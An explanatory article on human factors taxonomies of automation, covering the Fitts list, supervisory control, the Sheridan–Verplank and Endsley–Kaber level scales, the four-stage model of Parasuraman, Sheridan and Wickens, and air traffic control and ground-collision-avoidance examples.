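# Stages, levels and degree of automation: the taxonomies and the dispute over them

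## Background: dividing work between people and machines

Human factors is the study of how people work with equipment, and one of its oldest practical questions is which parts of a job should go to a person and which to a machine. At first researchers assigned each function to one or the other. Since the late 1970s they have also graded how much of a function the machine does, which is called the level of automation. The stage of automation is the part of the work the machine does, from gathering information to carrying out an action. Many researchers combine level and stage into a single ordering, the degree of automation, and use it to predict when automation will help the people who work with it and when it will leave them worse off. Others think the ordering is unsound, or that it describes the wrong thing.

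Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, whose 2000 model is the basis for much of the field's work, define automation as a device or system that partly or fully performs a function that a person did or could do. An automatic telephone exchange fits this definition because switchboard operators once connected the calls, but a radar transmitter does not, because no person could send out radio pulses and time the echoes. A machine need not take over a whole function to count as automation, and most of the later argument is about how to describe the cases where it takes over only part of one.

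### The Fitts list

Engineers use the term *function allocation* for dividing a job between people and machines. The best-known early attempt to give it a scientific basis came out of plans for American air traffic control. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951) compared people with the machines of the day in eleven statements, now known as the Fitts list.

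They judged that people were better at detecting very faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for years and recalling the relevant part, reasoning from particular cases to general principles, and exercising judgement. Machines, in their view, were better at responding fast and applying force smoothly, doing repetitive work, holding information briefly and erasing it completely, calculating and deducing, and doing many things at once.

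Measurements supported some of the entries. The eye can detect the flare of a match fifteen miles away on a dark night. Pilots who had been blindfolded and disoriented in experiments took about a second and a half after seeing their instruments to begin righting the aircraft, and an autopilot would have been much quicker. Fitts and colleagues admitted that other entries were little better than informed opinion and that nobody could foresee what machines might do in future. Machine learning has since invalidated the entry on reasoning from cases to principles.

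The list suggests giving each function to whichever side, person or machine, does it better. This rule makes allocation all or nothing, with no option for a machine to propose and a person to approve, or for the two to share a function. Finding two aircraft on a collision course, for example, requires both sizing up a pattern of traffic, which people do better according to the list, and calculating future positions, which machines do better. Under the rule, a designer must either split the job into smaller functions or give all of it to one side.

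Elsewhere in the same work, Fitts and colleagues described four kinds of traffic-control system, distinguished by how far people take part: fully automatic control; automatic control with people monitoring; semi-automatic control in which people perform certain critical functions; and control by people with the help of better displays, computers and communication links. This is already a rough scale of automation, though it grades a whole system rather than a single function.

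The main concern in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (1951) was automatic control with a human monitor. People with little to do for long periods become bored and inattentive and sometimes fall asleep, and a controller who must take over in an emergency needs to know the current traffic picture and how it looked shortly before. The report recommended that machines check people instead. The railways had long worked this way, with people moving the traffic and mostly automatic equipment guarding against collisions. Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee that submitted the report, was not convinced. He noted in the foreword that readers might question so low a view of human monitors, and he thought that research could settle the matter.

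Researchers still use the list as a starting point. Mol, Prendergast and colleagues (2025), for example, returned to it in *Fitts' List Revisited* for an experiment on a physical task that a person and a robot do together. The list has been criticized for nearly as long as it has existed. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) agreed with several earlier writers that it was no longer sufficient, because it left out how the person and computer work together and how the person maintains the skill and motivation to do the remaining work. Sidney Dekker and David Woods later went further and rejected the question of who does what altogether.

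### Supervisory control

By the early 1980s many operators no longer worked their machines by hand, but told a computer what to do and watched it work. Engineers call this supervisory control, and *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) gives it a strict and a loose definition. In the strict sense, one or more people set the starting conditions for a computer, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer closes the control loop. This means that it senses the result of an action and corrects for it without a new instruction, as a thermostat does when it switches the heating on and off to stay near a set temperature. The loose sense also includes computers that only condense data for a display, or that turn a short command into detailed actions with no immediate feedback.

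The term rests on a comparison with managing staff. A manager gives general directions, and the staff work out the details and report back in summary. The supervisor of a machine goes through a similar cycle of five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring what it does, intervening when necessary, and learning from the experience to plan better next time. A lift attendant does a very simple version of this job when he sees a passenger coming and overrides the automatic doors by pressing the button to reopen them.

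In a larger system the supervisor cannot follow everything, so must decide how much to rely on the machine. Sheridan and Hennessy point out that the supervisor's behaviour depends on how trustworthy the system seems, which may differ from how trustworthy it is. A supervisor who trusts it too little may spend so long checking its work that doing the task by hand would be quicker.

Monitoring and intervening are the troublesome steps. Bainbridge, who wrote mainly about process plants, observed that designers who want to eliminate the operator as unreliable still leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These tasks can be an arbitrary collection, and they often include taking over in a crisis. Yet manual skill decays without use, so an experienced operator who has only been monitoring may have become inexperienced. Knowledge of the plant's current state also takes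 time to build, and an operator who has to take over at once does not have that time. Operators of manual plants would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Citing laboratory studies of vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that people can keep effective visual attention on a display where very little happens for only about half an hour. If the computer has the job because it decides faster and on more information than a person can, the operator can't check each decision as it is made and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. A system that rarely fails may need the greatest investment in training, because its operators get the least practice.

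### A controller and a conflict detector

Air traffic control illustrates these difficulties well. According to the National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), the pressure to automate it comes from the need for safety and efficiency, the availability of the technology, and a wish to support the controller. Much of a controller's job is to spot conflicts, which are pairs of aircraft that will come too close unless somebody moves one of them.

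Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, tested 204 students on a simulation of air traffic control. Two aircraft were in conflict if they would pass within five nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. Half the students had a tool that highlighted every pair of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths. Some of those pairs would stay just far enough apart, so the student still had to judge which ones would conflict and then act. The other half had a tool that resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft up 1,000 feet and logging the change. Each student met thirty conflicts over three half-hour sessions. Both tools handled twenty-four correctly and missed six, and the display still showed the automation as active when it missed one.

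Workload is the demand a task makes relative to a person's capacity to meet it. Students rated their workload every three minutes on a scale from 1 to 10. Their ratings were lower with the resolving tool, as expected, but the difference was not statistically significant. People with too little to do may stop paying attention, but too much workload is also a problem. When students rated their workload above their own average, they were less likely to catch the next conflict that the tool missed.

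Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what comes next. For the controller this means seeing that two aircraft are both at 37,000 feet, understanding that their paths cross, and foreseeing that they will reach the crossing point at nearly the same time. Either tool can weaken this grasp by doing some of the looking. According to Wickens, in *Human-Automation Interaction Research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013), people can also lose it because they remember actions less well when they did not come up with them. A controller may see an aircraft at 38,000 feet and not recall that the tool put it there, or why.

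Complacency is harder to define. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a paper on measuring how prone people are to it, defines a person as complacent when they are monitoring an automated system, check it less often than they should, and perform badly as a result. An example is a controller who stops scanning the map because the tool usually finds the conflicts, and therefore misses one. In practice, many researchers measure only the poor performance, and count a missed or very late response to an automation error as complacency. Complacency then cannot also explain the missed response. Using it as an explanation requires separate evidence of how often the person looked, and a standard for how often they should have looked.

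Operators are "out of the loop" when they have become too detached from the work to resume it easily. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, attribute the problem to complacency and a decline in vigilance over time. When the automation does something unexpected, the operator has trouble understanding the system or taking back manual control.

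Researchers therefore need to measure performance twice. Routine performance is how well the person and machine do together while the automation works as intended, which in the simulation means on the twenty-four conflicts that the tool handled correctly. Failure performance is how well the person copes when the automation stops or errs, as it did on the other six. It is often called return-to-manual performance when the person has to take over the task, as here. A tool can score very well on the first measure and poorly on the second. The claim that this happens more as the degree of automation rises is called the lumberjack effect.

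Griffiths and colleagues concentrated on failure performance. Students with the resolving tool took 12.1 seconds longer than students with the highlighting tool to resolve a conflict that their tool had missed. An aircraft at 510 knots, a typical airliner's speed, covers about 1.7 nautical miles in that time, a third of the required horizontal separation. But the two groups did not differ significantly in the share of missed conflicts that they caught. These results are compatible because the response time covers only the conflicts that a student resolved. Whether the resolving tool appears to worsen failure performance therefore depends on whether one measures response time or the share of conflicts caught.

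### Kinds of scale

Whether "more automated" can serve as a scale depends on the kind of scale. A nominal scale only sorts things into kinds, as bus route numbers do. Route 40 is not more of anything than route 20. An ordinal scale ranks things without measuring how far apart they are, like the finishing places in a race, where the winner may have been ahead by a second or by ten minutes. On an interval scale, equal differences represent equal amounts, so the rise from 10 to 15 degrees Celsius is the same as the rise from 20 to 25.

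Readers can easily mistake an ordinal scale for an interval one when its levels are numbered. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* contains a typical example, a scale for how well existing safeguards would detect a failure, from 1 for almost certain detection with automatic prevention to 10 for a failure that nothing would detect in time. A 9 is worse than a 6, but the wording doesn't make the step from 1 to 2 equal to the step from 9 to 10, so it is unclear what an average of such scores would mean. The same question applies to the workload ratings in the air traffic simulation, which Griffiths and colleagues averaged. Averaging such ratings is common practice and assumes that the steps are roughly equal.

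An ordinal scale requires that any two things can be ranked, even if they tie, but a partial order leaves some pairs unranked. Suppose someone choosing a flat cares only about the rent and the journey to work. A flat that is both cheaper and closer to work than another ranks higher than it. But a cheap flat far from the office and an expensive one next to it can't be ranked until the person decides how much rent an hour of travel is worth.

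Two tools for handling conflicts between aircraft can also automate different parts of the job. One might search the whole sector for conflicts, while the controller moves the aircraft. With the other, the controller might search for conflicts and pick out a pair of aircraft, and the tool would then choose the new altitude and send the instruction. Calling either tool more automated requires a rule for weighing searching against acting.

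## The ten-level scale of Sheridan and Verplank

The best-known scale of automation comes from a study of underwater vehicles by Sheridan and Verplank (1978), both at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* reviewed how people control such vehicles from a distance, especially the vehicles' sensors and mechanical arms. The scale was a small part of the 188-page report, which ranged from communication links to programming languages for mechanical arms.

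### Sharing and trading control under the sea

A teleoperator is a machine with sensors and motors that a person controls from elsewhere. In the 1970s, teleoperators were appealing for underwater work because commercial divers in the North Sea were dying at a high rate, and crewed submersibles needed expensive pressure hulls and life support. Television cameras already worked in dimmer light than the human eye could. But remote arms were slow and clumsy compared with hands, and signals between the operator and the vehicle could arrive late or distorted.

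Full automation was not a realistic alternative. A fixed machine could do the underwater jobs that were the same every time, but many jobs varied, and nobody knew how to build a robot that could work out an unfamiliar job for itself. The MIT group therefore wanted to add modest computer help to the teleoperator and leave the planning and important decisions to a person. They expected computers to eventually take over some human functions, but thought this would increase the demands on other human functions.

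The group distinguished two ways for the operator and the computer to work together. They *share* control when both work on the same task at the same time. The computer can then make the operator's work easier or extend what the operator can do. They *trade* control when the operator hands a task over completely or takes it back. The computer can also serve as a backup in case the operator fails.

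SUPERMAN, a system T. L. Brooks was developing at MIT for a thesis, shows how trading worked. The operator could move the remote arm directly, for example with a master control whose movements the arm copied. The operator could also build up a program by moving the arm and pressing a button for each command.

To write a program that takes a nut off a bolt, the operator placed the gripper on the nut and recorded the position, set the grip strength, then turned the gripper by 180 degrees and recorded that position. The next command pulled the nut outwards. If the arm met more than a set resistance, the nut was still on its thread, so the arm moved back, let go and repeated the turn. Otherwise, the nut was free and the program ended. A second program put the nut in a box, and the operator could join the two programs under a single button.

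The operator could interrupt at any moment by pulling on the master control or pressing a stop button. By then the arm had moved and the master control had not, so their positions no longer matched, which complicated even this simple handover.

### The ten levels in two versions

Sheridan and Verplank gave a finer description than the broad categories of sharing and trading, listing ten ways to divide a decision between a person and a computer. Their table set out who requests the options, generates them, selects one, approves it, starts the action and reports it. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, describe the levels as the result of assigning such verbs to the person or the computer.

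Most researchers now use a shorter version of the scale that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000 alongside their model of four stages of automation. The table below paraphrases both versions.

| Level | 1978 version | 2000 version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out | The computer gives no help |
| 2 | The computer helps by working out the options | The computer offers a complete set of options |
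| 3 | The computer helps work out the options and suggests one, which the person need not follow | The computer narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, which the person may or may not carry out | The computer suggests one option |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
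| 6 | The computer selects an action and tells the person in plenty of time to stop it | The computer gives the person a limited time to veto the action, then carries it out |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always tells the person what it did | The computer acts, then always tells the person |
| 8 | As level 7, but it tells the person only if asked | It tells the person only if asked |
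| 9 | As level 7, but it decides whether to tell the person | It decides whether to tell the person |
| 10 | The computer decides whether to do the job at all and, if it does it, whether to tell the person | The computer decides everything and acts, ignoring the person |

The shorter version is easier to remember, but it dropped the breakdown into verbs and changed the meaning of several levels. Level 1 changed the most. In the 1978 version, the computer could carry out the action even at this level, which makes sense for a remote arm whose operator can act only through a machine, whereas in the 2000 version it does nothing. Both versions are still in use, sometimes together. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019), a paper on extracting information from text, describes the lowest levels as the 1978 version does but prints a table adapted from the 2000 version.

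The shorter version also dropped the person's request for options. At level 2 of the 1978 table, the person asks for options and the computer supplies them. In the 2000 version, the computer simply offers them, so the scale no longer distinguishes tools that give options only on request from tools that give them unprompted. This difference can matter as much as the number of options to someone busy with another task.

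The 2000 version of the scale changed "plenty of time" at level 6 to a restricted time. The American Patriot air-defence system can give its operators about fifteen seconds to veto a launch. This fits the 2000 wording but not the original, since fifteen seconds is hardly plenty of time to find out whether a target is an enemy missile. Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the Iraq War. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Shneiderman (2020) counts these shootdowns among the disasters of excessive autonomy.

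Level 10 also changed. In the 1978 scale, the computer can leave the job undone and may tell the person what it did, but in the 2000 scale it ignores the person.

Other retellings also differ. In an article on SKYbrary, an online library of aviation safety, the computer at level 3 ranks the options by priority, whereas in the 2000 version it discards most of them. A controller who sees twelve ranked options can still pick the ninth, which would be missing if the computer showed only the best three. A level number is therefore ambiguous unless the writer says which version it comes from.

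### One conflict at six levels

Suppose two aircraft at 37,000 feet, one flying north and one flying east, will pass too close to each other in six minutes. A controller has to prevent this, and the simplest solution is to send the northbound aircraft up to 38,000 feet.

At level 1 the controller thinks of possible solutions, such as a climb, a descent or a turn, and chooses one. In the 2000 version she also gives the instruction to the pilot herself, whereas in the 1978 version she could enter it and let the computer transmit it.

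At level 4, the controller's screen shows one recommendation, that the northbound aircraft climb. The computer has searched for and compared the options, but she can give a different instruction or none, and no aircraft changes its path until she speaks to a pilot.

Level 5 adds a button that the controller can press to have the computer send the instruction. If she is busy with another part of the sector and does not press it, both aircraft stay at 37,000 feet and the conflict remains.

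At level 6 the computer shows the recommendation with a countdown of, say, thirty seconds, then sends the instruction unless the controller cancels it. Even if the recommendation and the controller are the same as at level 5, doing nothing has the opposite result. A distracted controller lets a bad instruction through, whereas at level 5 she fails to resolve a real conflict.

At level 7 the computer sends the instruction at once and then tells the controller. She can still override it, but only by giving a new instruction to an aircraft that is already climbing. The resolving tool in the experiment by Griffiths and colleagues is at this level, since it acted first and logged the change afterwards.

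At level 10 the computer also decides whether the conflict needs any action, and it need not tell her anything. She may watch two aircraft converge without knowing whether the computer has judged them safe or missed them.

The scale measures different things at different levels. From level 1 to level 4, the computer takes over more of the decision-making. Levels 5 and 6 differ in whether the computer needs the controller's permission to act, and levels 7 to 9 differ in what the controller is told afterwards. This mixture is one reason researchers dispute whether the levels form a proper ranking.

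None of the levels covers who noticed the conflict. In the same experiment, the tool that highlighted possible conflicts offered no solutions. It is therefore at level 1 on the 2000 scale, where the computer gives no help, even though finding conflicts is a large part of a controller's work.

### The rival scale of Endsley and Kaber

Unlike the ten-level scale, the main alternative includes monitoring. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, assign four roles to the person, the computer or both: *monitoring* displays to see what state the system is in, *generating* options or strategies, *selecting* one of them, and *implementing* it.

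Endsley and Kaber wanted a scale that would suit many kinds of work, including manufacturing, air traffic control, flying and the control of remote machines. In all of these, people pursue several goals at once, under time pressure, while several tasks compete for their attention. Like Bainbridge, they worried about designers who automate whatever they can and leave the person to watch. In their 1997 article they cite an airliner that crashed on take-off from Detroit in 1987, killing all but one of the people on board. The flaps and slats were not set for take-off, the crew had not checked them, and the automatic warning they relied on failed. Endsley and Kaber intended the levels between manual control and full automation to keep people involved, and they tested all ten levels with thirty students.

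| Level | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| 2. Action support | Both | Person | Person | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Person | Person | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Both | Person | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Person | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
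| 7. Rigid system | Both | Computer | Person | Computer |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

Some neighbouring levels differ in small but important ways. With decision support, a controller can add her own solution to the computer's list, while in a rigid system she can only choose from the list, however poor it is. "Supervisory control", level 9, is also narrower here than in the usual sense of instructing a computer and watching it work. The computer generates the options, selects one and implements it, and the person shares only in the monitoring.

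Four roles with three possible assignments each give 81 combinations, and the scale includes ten of them. No row of the table matches the highlighting tool example, in which the student and the tool both monitored and the student did everything else. The closest rows are manual control, which omits the tool's monitoring, and action support, in which the tool also carries out part of the action.

The scales classify SUPERMAN's program for removing a nut differently. The operator worked out every step and then handed the job to the computer, which is level 1 in the 1978 version. On Endsley and Kaber's scale it is level 3, batch processing, because the person generates and selects the options and the computer implements the choice. The 2000 version has no natural place for it, because level 1 excludes any help from the computer and level 2 requires the computer to offer options, which SUPERMAN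 did not do. If the operator instead steered the arm with the master control, the machine would move down Endsley and Kaber's scale, probably to action support, but stay at level 1 in the 1978 version.

In other cases, Sheridan and Verplank's older scale makes finer distinctions than Endsley and Kaber's. Suppose a tool finds a solution to a traffic conflict and sends the instruction itself while the controller monitors the traffic. Endsley and Kaber would put this tool at level 9 whether the controller has thirty seconds to cancel the instruction, is told about it afterwards or is told only if she asks, because their table of four roles has no column for vetoes or reports. Sheridan and Verplank would put these three designs at levels 6, 7 and 8 respectively. Their scale is therefore more useful for deciding how much say a person should keep over a computer's choice, and Endsley and Kaber's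 for deciding which parts of the work the person should still do.

### How seriously to take the levels

In a remark from 2000 that Shneiderman quotes, Sheridan wrote that the scale's published levels had surprisingly been "taken more seriously than were expected". Sheridan's later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, explains that the scale was a reply to the popular notion that a system is either automated or not. Critics complained that the scale gave designers no guidance on which level to choose. Sheridan responds in the book that the 1978 report was never meant to give any.

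These recollections date from decades later, but they agree with what the MIT group wrote at the time. The group admitted that it had no quantitative theory behind its scheme of sharing and trading control, but valued the scheme as an aid to thinking. Shneiderman himself writes instead that computer autonomy was a central goal of the levels. That does not fit a project that set out to give human operators modest help from a computer, though it may describe how later designers read the scale.

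Researchers still sort systems by the ten levels. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) applied the 2000 version of the scale to 36 systems for exploring data with interactive charts, in which either the user or the software can take the next step. The systems fell into only five of the ten levels, and 20 systems offered the user a few options to choose from. One system suggested several options in one part and only one option in another, so no single level described the whole system.

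## The four-stage model of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens

The ten levels leave out the work that comes before a decision, such as finding an aircraft and predicting its path. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) kept the ten levels for decisions and added three other functions that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, and carrying out the chosen action. Each function has its own range from fully manual to fully automatic, so a designer no longer has to describe a whole system with one number.

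The model had a direct forerunner. Two years earlier, the National Research Council had divided automation in air traffic control into three scales, one for all information work, one for decisions and one for action. The action scale had only two values, manual and automated. A system's place on the information scale depended on six features:

- filtering out what the user does not need
- sending information to the people who need it
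- combining raw data, for example turning the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft into the time until they meet
- showing how certain the information is
- checking sensors against each other
- answering requests, where understanding ordinary language counts as more automation than understanding fixed commands

The level of information automation was high in a system with all six features and low in a system with none. The panel regarded the levels on its scales as qualitative, not ordinal. The 2000 model split the information scale into acquisition and analysis, and gave action a range of levels instead of two.

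### The four stages

The stages follow a simple account of how people process information. A person senses something, works out what it means, decides what to do and does it. Each step has a counterpart that a machine could perform.

*Information acquisition* corresponds to sensing and directing attention. At a low level, the machine moves a sensor. For example, civilian air traffic radars sweep the sky in a fixed pattern, while some military radars can lock on to a target and follow it. At a moderate level, the machine organizes the incoming information, such as by listing aircraft in order of priority or highlighting one that may have a problem. At a high level, it filters the information, showing the controller some items and hiding the rest.

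The difference between highlighting and filtering matters most when the software is wrong. If the software fails to identify an aircraft as relevant to a conflict, filtering removes it from the screen, while highlighting leaves it there in its ordinary colour, where an attentive controller may still notice it.

*Information analysis* corresponds to perception, working memory and inference, all of which happen before a decision. At a low level, automation can make predictions. A cockpit display, for example, might extend a nearby aircraft's path to show where it is heading. At a higher level, automation can integrate several variables into a single value or picture. For example, controllers at some airports with converging approach paths once had to imagine the spacing between an aircraft on one path and an aircraft on the other. A display aid now projects one aircraft onto the other's path,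 so they can see the spacing directly.

The reason for ranking integration above prediction is less clear. The National Research Council's example, the time until two aircraft meet, is a prediction that also combines several variables into one number. For this stage, the model describes two kinds of help and a plausible order for them, but nothing as detailed as the ten levels.

*Decision and action selection* corresponds to choosing between options, and here the model uses the ten levels in their 2000 wording. Unlike an analysis, a decision requires a valuation of the possible outcomes, whether stated or built in. Software can calculate that two aircraft will pass four miles apart without one, but to recommend a turn it must rank the risk of a collision as worse than a delay.

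Parasuraman and colleagues illustrate the levels with two systems that keep aircraft from flying into the ground. A ground-proximity warning system is at level 4 because it tells the pilot to pull up, but the pilot may ignore it. An automatic ground collision avoidance system, then only proposed for combat aircraft, takes control and pulls up if the pilot does not. They put it at level 7, where the computer acts and then informs the person. It could arguably go at level 6, since the pilot has a chance to act first.

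*Action implementation* corresponds to the response, and automation at this stage replaces a person's hand or voice. The level of automation can vary even on a photocopier, where the user can sort the pages by hand or have the machine sort, collate and staple them. In air traffic control, a handoff transfers an aircraft from the controller of one sector of airspace to the controller of the next. Once the controller has decided to hand over the aircraft, a single key press carries out the transfer.

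### Two automation profiles

A system's levels at the four stages make up its automation profile. Parasuraman and colleagues sketch one imaginary system with a fairly high level at acquisition and low levels elsewhere, and another with high levels at every stage. The table below gives a more concrete comparison, between the two ground-avoidance systems. Only the decision levels come from the 2000 model. The model does not define numbered levels for the other stages, so those numbers are rough illustrations on a scale from 1 (fully manual) to 10 (fully automatic).

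| Stage | Ground-proximity warning | Automatic ground collision avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | 9 | 9 |
| Information analysis | 7 | 8 |
| Decision and action selection | 4 | 7 |
| Action implementation | 1 | 10 |

Both systems automatically measure the aircraft's position and motion and work out whether it is in danger of hitting the ground. They differ in the decision and action stages. One recommends a climb and leaves the pilot to pull back the stick, while the other decides to climb and flies the manoeuvre itself.

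The profile shows where the systems differ, which a single level would not. But the four numbers are not fully independent. At level 5 and above, the computer by definition carries out the action, with or without approval, so a system can't be at level 7 for decisions and leave the action to the pilot. The National Research Council had recognized this in its three-scale version, where the choice between manual and automated action existed only at the lower levels of decision automation. For example, a controller who receives a suggestion can speak the instruction to the pilot or press a key to send it, but no longer has that choice once the computer sends instructions itself.

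### Choosing a stage and a level

Parasuraman and colleagues intended the model to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far. In their procedure, the designer first chooses which of the four stages to automate and picks a provisional level for each. The designer then tests how that level affects the people who will use the system. If the effects are acceptable, the designer considers how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of its mistakes would be, and may lower the level. The designer repeats the procedure until the design no longer needs to change.

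The procedure starts with four effects on people. The first is mental workload. Automation can reduce it by sparing people a search or a calculation, but can also increase it if they have to enter a lot of data or set up the machine when they are already busy. The second is situation awareness, which may suffer when the machine makes changes that the person would otherwise have made.

The third is complacency, a familiar risk with tools that make decisions, but people can also become complacent with tools that only supply information. A highlight draws attention to one aircraft and away from the others, which is harmless only if the highlight is right. The last is the loss of skill that Bainbridge described. To counter it, the National Research Council advised regular training and designing systems so that recovery from a failure would not depend on skills likely to fade.

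Some of these four effects are harder to test than others. An afternoon's simulation can measure workload and may detect complacency, but skills fade over months or years. A designer who relied only on short trials could approve a level of automation before its main drawback appeared.

Reliability and the consequences of errors are secondary criteria, but they can still lead designers to reject a level that did well in the tests. The National Research Council warned designers about reliability figures such as 0.997, which would mean three failures in a thousand. These figures are estimates of an average, and they are very uncertain when failures are very rare. They also leave out failures that analysts have not thought of. The council's panel doubted that any analyst would have predicted that a construction worker with a digger would cut the power to New York's approach control centre.

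The usual measure of risk is the probability of an error multiplied by the harm it causes. Suppose one tool makes a bad handoff once in a hundred times, and each one takes a minute of a controller's time. The expected loss is 0.6 seconds per handoff. Suppose another tool sends a dangerous instruction only once in a million times, but each one has a one in ten chance of destroying an aircraft with 200 people on board. The expected loss is one life for every 50,000 instructions. The second tool is therefore the one that needs a person to check it, even though it errs ten thousand times less often.

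This procedure sets upper bounds on the levels of automation. If the tests and the risks permit level 4 for resolving conflicts, the designer should not go above it, but may well choose level 2 or leave the task to the controller. The National Research Council made a related recommendation against automating a function merely because the technology was available.

Parasuraman and colleagues describe the model as an objective basis for choosing what to automate. The testing is objective, since a designer can measure workload and missed failures. But the procedure has no formula for weighing one result against another. If level 6 reduces workload but also weakens situation awareness, two designers with the same data could reasonably set different bounds. Parasuraman and colleagues expected such trade-offs and did not think there would be a simple answer.

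### Recommended levels for air traffic control

For future air traffic control systems, Parasuraman and colleagues recommended high levels of automation for information acquisition and analysis, as long as the tools proved reliable. They also accepted high levels for low-risk decisions. For riskier decisions, they recommended going no higher than level 4, at which the computer suggests one option and the controller can reject it.

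The National Research Council had given nearly the same advice in 1998, illustrating it with two examples. Handing an aircraft to the next controller has predictable consequences and little risk, so a computer could make that decision. The outcome of an instruction to an aircraft is less certain, because the pilot may be unable to comply or may follow it incorrectly. Exceeding the bound for such instructions would require evidence that controllers would stay vigilant, keep their skills and their grasp of the traffic, and continue to work well as a team. It would also require a way to separate the aircraft if the automation failed.

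By this standard, the resolving tool that Griffiths and colleagues later tested exceeded the limit because it made risky decisions at level 7. The highlighting tool was well within the recommendations.

Automatic ground collision avoidance would also break the rule if the rule applied everywhere, since few decisions are riskier than taking control of a fighter aircraft close to the ground. Yet the system seems to have worked well. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, it has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since F-16s began to carry it in September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 12 saves and 13 pilots. Both organizations have an interest in the system's reputation, but the pilots' survival is fairly solid evidence that it works. The F-35 received the system in 2019, and Holloman Air Force Base's *Airmen work on the life-saving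 automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) shows it still in use on F-16s in May 2026.

The explanation is that the pilot may be unable to respond. Lockheed Martin notes that hard manoeuvres can make a pilot black out or lose all sense of which way is up. An unconscious pilot can neither act on a recommendation nor approve an action. Parasuraman and colleagues allowed for high automation of risky decisions when a person could not respond in time, as when a nuclear reactor shuts itself down. A controller with six minutes to separate two aircraft has time to respond. The bound of level 4 is therefore a judgement about air traffic control, where a person usually has time to think, and does not follow from risk alone.

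### Whether a manual last step catches errors

Parasuraman and colleagues linked their recommendations for decision automation and action automation. If a computer has a large part in a risky decision, they wanted a person to keep some part in carrying it out, because the last step gives that person a chance to catch the computer's error. The National Research Council advised the same when a computer narrows the options to a few, and especially when it suggests only one. A controller who has pressed "accept" many times that day may do so again without taking in the instruction, but has to take it in to speak it aloud.

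The panel applied this reasoning to data link, which sends instructions to the cockpit as digital messages instead of by voice. An aircraft's flight management system, the computer that holds its route, could load these messages automatically. The panel recommended that it load messages affecting control of the aircraft only when the pilot actively chose to load them.

The idea is sensible, but research on pilots at the time gave it only weak support. In *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, Olson and Sarter (1999) distinguished two kinds of conflict that a pilot should catch before agreeing to a machine's proposal. In a goal conflict, the instruction is wrong, as when an aircraft is told to descend to an altitude above its current one. In an implementation conflict, the instruction is acceptable but the automation carries it out in a way the pilot did not expect.

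*Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, Olson's (1999) dissertation on the same problem, found that pilots often failed to detect conflicts and so accepted proposals they should have refused. They did worst with implementation conflicts, especially when the automation did more than they expected. Time pressure and high trust in air traffic control also made detection worse. Olson attributed the failures to pilots' inability to predict what the automation would do and to its poor feedback about its goals and actions.

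An earlier experiment bears on whether manual work helps. Hahn and Hansman (1992), in *An Experimental Study of the Effects of Automation on Pilot Situational Awareness*, put nine airline pilots in a simulator and sent them a series of route changes during descent. Some of the changes were deliberately bad, such as those that sent the aircraft into a thunderstorm or towards the wrong destination. In some runs the pilots typed each change into the flight management system by hand, and in others the system loaded it automatically.

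Pilots caught 64% of routing errors with automatic loading and 42% with manual entry, the opposite of what we would expect if typing made them think about the instruction. Hahn and Hansman suggest that typing took up attention the pilots could have spent judging whether the route made sense, and several pilots said much the same. The result is tentative because there were only 52 routing errors, too few for statistical significance, and the simulator's unfamiliar keypad may have made manual entry harder than usual.

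How the instruction was presented made a larger difference. When the new route was drawn on the same screen as the weather radar, pilots immediately noticed every route into a storm. With text or voice, they noticed only about half immediately and nearly all of the rest later in the procedure. This result was statistically significant.

Parasuraman and colleagues cite this experiment only for the time that manual data entry takes, but it also suggests a refinement of their advice. A manual last step is useful because it gives the operator a moment to judge, and the manual work itself can interfere with that judgement. A pilot who looks at a clear picture of the proposed route and then presses one button can still refuse it, and may be better placed to do so than one who is busy typing.

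### Changing the level during use

A system's level of automation, and perhaps its stage, can change with the situation, which Parasuraman and colleagues call adaptive automation. An air-defence system might run at a low level until it detects an attack and then take over the defensive measures. Other systems automate more when the operator's performance drops or when signals such as heart rate suggest overload. The National Research Council favoured adaptable automation, a related arrangement in which users adjust the level themselves. Its panel expected this to help with workload and complacency and to keep manual skills in use.

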